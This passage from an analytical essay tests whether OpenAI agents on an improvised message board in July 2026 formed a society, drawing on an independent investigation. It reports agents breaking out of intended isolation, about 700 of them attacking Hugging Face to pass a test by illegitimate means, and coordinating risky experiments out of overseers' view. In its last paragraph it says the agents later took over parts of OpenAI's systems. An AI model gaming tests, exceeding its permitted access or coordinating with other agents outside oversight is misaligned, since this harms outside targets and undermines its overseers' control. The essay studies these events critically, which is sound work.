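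The absence of contracts, prices or enforcement does not settle whether agents share an objective. If every agent benefits only from the joint result, the absence is irrelevant, because the agents have nothing to trade and no reason to cheat. If they also have private rewards that conflict with the joint result, the absence is a reason to expect cooperation to fail, and a short period of harmony is weaker evidence of a shared objective. But a lack of enforcement can also be evidence for one. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents reportedly risked their own tasks for others. If nobody could have punished them for refusing, fear of punishment cannot explain what they did, and a shared objective becomes more likely.

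## A case put through all the tests: the agents' message board of July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, intending to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass their test by illegitimate means.

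Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the most detailed account of the board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Researchers who studied Moltbook from outside had no comparable material. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

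Observers soon described the board in the same grand terms they had used for Moltbook. The blogger Policy Tensor (2026), in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, announced the discovery of an "agent society" with a division of labour and a hierarchy. The title comes from the board's first message, in which an agent asked for help with an impossible task. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, counted three civilisations in three months, with this board as the second. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, called the board a "complex mini-society of AIs".

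### Who assigned the roles

No person assigned the roles on the board. Each agent had its own task, and one noted in its reasoning that the task did not tell agents to help each other. Agents that only followed their prompts would have worked alone.

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* denies that OpenAI's models adopted these habits spontaneously. It cites the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who explained that the company now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain their behavior. The investigators did not pursue this because it was outside their remit.

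Training can explain why an agent answers a request for help, but not which agent took charge of which project. The claims that the agents form a society or share an objective depend on choices such as who takes charge of a project, so training does not refute them, but it does make general helpfulness weaker evidence for them.

Agents may also have taken their peers' messages as instructions. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective." If agents obeyed whatever they read, their cooperation would resemble a program carrying out commands. But one agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious, and others vetoed proposals or withdrew from experiments. A tester could measure how far obedience goes by posting requests that match the board's usual style but serve none of the board's projects.

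### Influence and common causes

Nearly all of these agents ran on one model, and they took the same test and had read the same published paper about it. On the evening of 8 July they founded two message boards about five hours apart. The founder of the second, which became the main board, did not know about the first. Agents immediately understood messages from one another that seem too terse for an outsider to follow. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared enough context to do this because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

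They also mistakenly concluded from the paper that the test included a check on how they had reached their answers. Much of their joint work was aimed at this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. Understanding AI warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink, and agents on the board did pass the mistaken belief on to newcomers. But copies of one model reading the same paper could easily have made the same mistake separately.

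Even so, the agents almost certainly influenced one another. A rule that the investigators think misses many cases identified 24,778 messages as replies to or from a named agent, equal to about 39% of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files. Agents also ran programs that others had posted. There is no need to calculate the null model here, because an agent without access to the board could not have answered another by name or used its files.

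The group's change of direction on 11 July is further evidence. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a breakthrough. The agents may all have been disposed to react in the same way, but they were reacting to news from other agents.

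The investigators had no control group. Tens of thousands of agents started the same test and most never used the board, so in principle those agents could have served as one. A comparison would have to match agents on task, model and budget, because those that found the board had usually received an impossible task. The investigators could not make this comparison because they had selected their transcripts for signs of the board or the attack.

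### A common aim and its cost

The agents with impossible tasks all wanted a general way to get a passing score. That could be a shared goal, or 1,200 private goals that were compatible because a method that worked for one agent would work for the others.

The attack on Hugging Face is compatible with private goals. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The analysts found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, while 21 wanted to help their peers, strengthen the group or return a favour. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

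Better evidence comes from what they call self-risking experiments, in which an agent endangered its own task to learn something for the rest. Some results could reach the board only after the agent that ran the experiment had shut down, so a lone agent could not have done this work. One participant reasoned that it would never see the result but that taking part would be altruistic. We would expect this behavior from agents with a shared goal, and a purely private goal does not explain it.

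How much volunteering shows about an agent's concern for others depends on what the agent gave up. Many volunteers had little budget left and believed that they had already disqualified themselves. In a made-up example, an agent can run an experiment that ends its own task but raises the chances of 100 others by 1 percentage point each, which adds one expected success. If its own chance of success is 2%, it should volunteer as long as it values another agent's success at more than 2% of its own. If its own chance is 60%, that threshold rises to 60%. So when an agent with almost no chance of success volunteers, it shows only that the agent cares at least slightly about the others.

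An agent called EARLY[big] seemed to have more to lose, because it had a very large budget left and worried that stopping early would forfeit its chance. (The brackets replace part of the name that OpenAI redacted.) Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it eventually concluded that the sacrifice was rational because its prospects were perhaps "already near zero". The investigators could not determine how the experiment went.

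Agent 49903, by contrast, called off a self-risking experiment minutes before submitting its work. It had proposed this type of experiment earlier, and several other agents had tried it. As its own task neared its end, it prepared a more ambitious version, but then estimated that the attempt would be useful in less than 5% of cases and might spoil its own result in more than 20%. The withdrawal does not refute a shared goal, because an agent that had one could still refuse a risk with so little likely benefit. But it shows that the agent still cared about its own task when it thought it had a real chance of passing.

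A few incidents on the board also served as accidental versions of the tests that disturb a partnership. In one team, agent B was responsible for a shared file. The file disappeared and B stopped responding. Agent D considered contacting the other members, tested its own copy of the file, and worried about breaking the team's rule that only one agent may write to that location. It looked up what a colleague had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown so that anyone could object, and put its copy in place. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over. An agent pursuing a shared goal should cover for a missing partner, though D might have done the same to protect its own chances.

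Another agent found on the last day that a route the group had been using was closed. It no longer needed the route but reasoned that it should still report the closure on the board, and it did. Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint goals predicts this kind of message. A general habit of reporting results, which the agents may have learned in training, would also produce it.

One agent did much of the organising. PHASEONE[big] joined about ten hours after the board opened and soon decided that there were "too many duplicate efforts". It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].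 The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

These figures show that the coordinator's assignments spread widely, but they don't show that the agents who received them shared its aim. An employee can do what a manager asks and care only about the salary. The agents on the board had no salary, but they may have complied out of habit, and nobody has checked whether they treated strangers differently.

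The investigators noticed no free-riding. Agents preferred work that would also help with their own task, but they did not try to leave the generally useful jobs to others. This is consistent with a shared goal, but also with agents joining whatever project they come across. One agent, for example, reasoned on arrival that it urgently needed to join the current team.

### What outlasted its authors

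Shared memory requires that a record change what a later agent does, and the clearest case is a handover. The agent that founded the main board, PHASEONE10841, learned that PHASEONE[big] had the same task and a much larger budget. It sent its successor a file of findings and projects in progress. PHASEONE[big] concluded from the file that it did not need to repeat one of the checks, and it expanded the work.

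The spread of mailboxes shows how a convention can start. At first, agents posted everything in one long list. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a section where others could leave it messages, and announced it on the board, but no one ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent, 23619E, had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. Within minutes it tried to leave a message in a colleague's mailbox, but the colleague had never heard of the practice and didn't have one. The colleague began using 23619E's mailbox about five hours later and then set up its own. Some hours after that, another agent looked at someone's mailbox, decided to adopt "this new convention" and created its own, which eventually held 124 entries. The investigators counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

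The double invention matters for the null model because if one copy of a model thinks of mailboxes, other copies with the same overcrowded list may think of them too. We therefore can't tell from the number of mailboxes how many agents copied the idea. We can tell from the agents' reasoning, at least in single cases, because it records what an agent had just read and why it did the same. In their wiki study, De Marzo and colleagues had to infer copying from what was visible on the page.

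A practice also has to continue after those who began it have left. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended them. All eleven agents that the AI analysts considered the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. On 13 July, another agent, CDA23, was coordinating much of the remaining work and helped introduce signed messages, which let agents prove who had written a post. A second wave of agents found the board after 13 July and took up signing from the first wave. This comes close to a replacement test, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the second wave because it fell outside the period they studied. The newcomers might well have thought of signatures themselves, so the evidence would be most convincing if they had copied arbitrary details of the format.

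OpenAI also ran an unplanned wipe test. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, agents had been leaving one another notes since training runs in May. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the system in early July, and within days agents had set up new message boards. The investigators' evidence suggests that agents reinvented the boards, since the founder of the main one came upon the idea through its own exploration. The tendency to build them therefore seems to lie in the models or in the situation OpenAI put them in. Patel describes the new boards as a civilisation rising from its predecessor's ashes, which implies more continuity than this evidence supports.

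### Budgets, swaps and the missing price

Each agent had a limited budget for its task, so its time was scarce. PHASEONE[big] often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run risky experiments. A market might have allocated the work similarly, because agents with little to lose could offer their time most cheaply, but the recruiters offered no payment. They argued that the volunteer had nothing to lose and that the others would gain a great deal.

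In one case, an agent authorised an experiment on the condition that the volunteer "accept permadeath", meaning that it would have no way to recover its task. The volunteer thought it over and accepted the condition but asked for nothing in return, so this was consent rather than a trade.

Wijk and colleagues found a few trades. In one, an agent asked another to run a monitoring program for it and offered to do the same in return. The other replied that the program was running. Each service required some of the provider's resources, and either agent could have refused, so the swap has the main elements of barter, although the quoted messages confirm delivery by only one of them. The investigators describe such trades as a very small minority of the activity. In most cases, agents shared information and tools without asking for anything in return, and still had them afterwards.

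The investigators' account contains nothing resembling a price. Swapping a service for the same service implies a one-to-one rate, but a single swap does not show that other agents would have accepted that rate. The investigators ran twelve automated searches over all the transcripts, but none was for trade or prices, so more examples could exist. Still, the evidence so far does not support the claim that the board had an economy.

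Agents divided up some scarce things by claiming them. An agent could declare itself the "owner" of a job or a shared file, and others were then supposed to leave it alone.

### Promises, holds and vetoes

The agents developed short commands for managing what they shared. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to tell them to break off, and VETO to block a proposal. These commands prove only that the agents had rules, so the important cases are those where an agent had a reason to break one.

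In the best of these cases, an agent wanted to email an outside researcher for access to a dataset. It was unsure whether this was proper and asked the board for "CONSENT_or_VETO". Another agent vetoed the email, calling it a form of manipulation, and the first agent dropped the plan. The veto seems to have settled the matter, though an agent with such doubts might have decided against the email on its own.

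A procedure for raising objections restrains an agent only if the others have time to object, and in another case they did not. One agent announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless someone objected, but it allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody answered in time, and it proceeded.

A third agent saw that many others were breaking a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. In Bicchieri's terms, this suggests that the hold was not a social norm for that agent, however strong its commitment looks, because its compliance did not depend on what the others did. It may have been following an instruction it had read. Another agent, considering whether to continue with the attack, noted that it was outside the intended scope but added, "peers doing it. We should continue." That is closer to a norm, since the agent gives other agents' behaviour as a reason for its own.

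The agent KAM1196A provides the fullest example of a promise. It agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent wrote "please honor commit" and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that consistency, fairness and the value of the result to others were reasons to go ahead. It resolved to honour the promise, though the investigators could not confirm that it did so. The promise may have changed its decision, or the benefit to the others may have been enough to persuade it.

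The investigators do not report any agent being punished for a breach. When one agent discovered that somebody had overwritten shared work despite its hold, it suspected a reckless or malicious colleague. It planned to restore the earlier version and post a veto, which would have undone the damage without penalizing the culprit. After an agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, it admitted the error, and the group responded by introducing signatures. Nineteen agents published keys for checking them, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. Signatures can prevent impersonation without anyone being punished, provided that agents check them. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

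The lack of sanctions in this account is weak evidence that there were none. The account describes about three clear breaches: the overwritten work, the hold that many agents ignored and KAM1196A's delay. Even if none of the three led to a sanction, the agents could still have been punishing up to 63% of breaches, at the 95% confidence level. The automated searches did not cover punishment, and a quiet sanction, such as no longer answering an agent's questions, would be hard to notice among 70,000 messages.

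### How reliable the account is

Wijk and colleagues could not read millions of words of transcript, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. The analyst agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators worry that the analyst agents exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. Any such bias would favour the claim that the board was a society.

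Of the twelve searches, the two most relevant to that claim were about large joint projects and team structures. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the resulting analysis. They published mainly striking cases, which prove that something happened at least once but not how often.

The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI allowed them to print only 30 excerpts of reasoning word for word, so they paraphrased the others. It also redacted the sizes of the agents' budgets, so outsiders cannot work out how much an agent gave up when it sacrificed its remaining budget. By 13 July the agents had still not found the general method they were looking for, and Wijk and colleagues cannot say how far cooperation helped or distracted the agents.

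The table applies the three grades of evidence to each property. None reaches the third grade, because nobody ran an experiment on the board.

| Property | Grade | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Second: agents that only followed their prompts would have worked alone | Repeat the test with a model that has had no training in collaboration |
| Mutual influence | Second: agents answered one another by name and used one another's files | Hide the board from a random half of the agents |
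| Shared goal | First: sacrifices, mostly cheap ones, and cover for a missing partner | Ask agents with good prospects of their own, and compare how they treat strangers |
| Shared memory | Second for records, first for conventions | Replace every agent and see which arbitrary habits remain |
| Negotiation over resources | First: a few swaps | Change what an agent can get elsewhere and see whether its terms change |
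| Prices | None found | Search for exchange rates that several agents accept |
| Commitments | First: promises and holds that some agents kept under pressure | Make the same requests of agents that have promised nothing |
| Enforcement | None found | Force breaches of a hold and follow what happens to the culprit |

### Society, organisation or story

Policy Tensor is right that the board had a division of labour. During the attack, agents specialised in different "lanes", and several coordinators assigned newcomers to them. But companies and work crews also divide labour, so this doesn't show that the agents formed a society. Signs that would distinguish a society include agents following rules because others do, and practices outlasting their founders. The board has isolated examples of the first and one promising but unexamined case of the second.

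OpenAI had given the agents budgets of different sizes, so the blog post is also wrong to ask how a hierarchy could arise spontaneously in "essentially a flat world". The agents worked out their roles themselves, but the differences in budget shaped them. The founder handed its work to PHASEONE[big] because the newcomer had more budget left, long-running agents became recruiters, and those about to run out became test subjects. Policy Tensor also gets the timing wrong, saying that more than fifty agents wrote 1,188 messages within an hour, while the investigators give three hours.

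Policy Tensor calls the result a "Big Man polity". Anthropologists use the term for communities whose leaders hold no office and have to win followers by persuasion and generosity. The comparison partly fits, since PHASEONE[big] shared its findings, apparently had no power to compel anyone, and lost influence as other coordinators appeared. However, a big man's followers choose him over his rivals, and we do not know whether agents compared coordinators or just accepted the first assignment they read.

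Others think readers have relied too heavily on the agents' language. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) notes that the board looked eerily like people talking because models communicate in English. This explains why readers thought of a civilisation, but not why an agent gave up a plan after a veto. The newsletter Contraptions makes a subtler suggestion, that language can be necessary to what an agent does and still be a false account of why it works. Its example is Cutie, a robot in an Isaac Asimov story that runs a power station well while believing that it serves a divine Master. Similarly, an agent's talk of the "collective" might make it more willing to take risks for others even if no collective exists in any stronger sense. That reading fits the evidence well, and it is a reason to judge the board by what agents did after reading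 a message rather than by what they called themselves.

Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* finds "civilisation" excessive but sees a possible beginning of "artificial organisation", in which agents use one another's information and produce results that no single agent's actions explain. The tests support this description better than the grander ones. But the article goes too far in denying the agents any sense of history, since agent D consulted precedent before it replaced the missing file. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, speaks of tribes instead. If a tribe is a group that favours its own members, the claim again depends on how the agents would have treated strangers.

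Later discoveries suggest the board was not unique. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, apparently the same agents whose naming habits De Marzo and colleagues measured. The discoverers believe these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If so, similar models started sharing notes in separate places, which again suggests a common disposition rather than a tradition passed between groups.

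Agents active after 13 July could provide a stricter test of memory, because many of the first wave had stopped by then. In that period, OpenAI's agents also took over parts of the company's systems. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* notes that no outside group has published an assessment of that episode.
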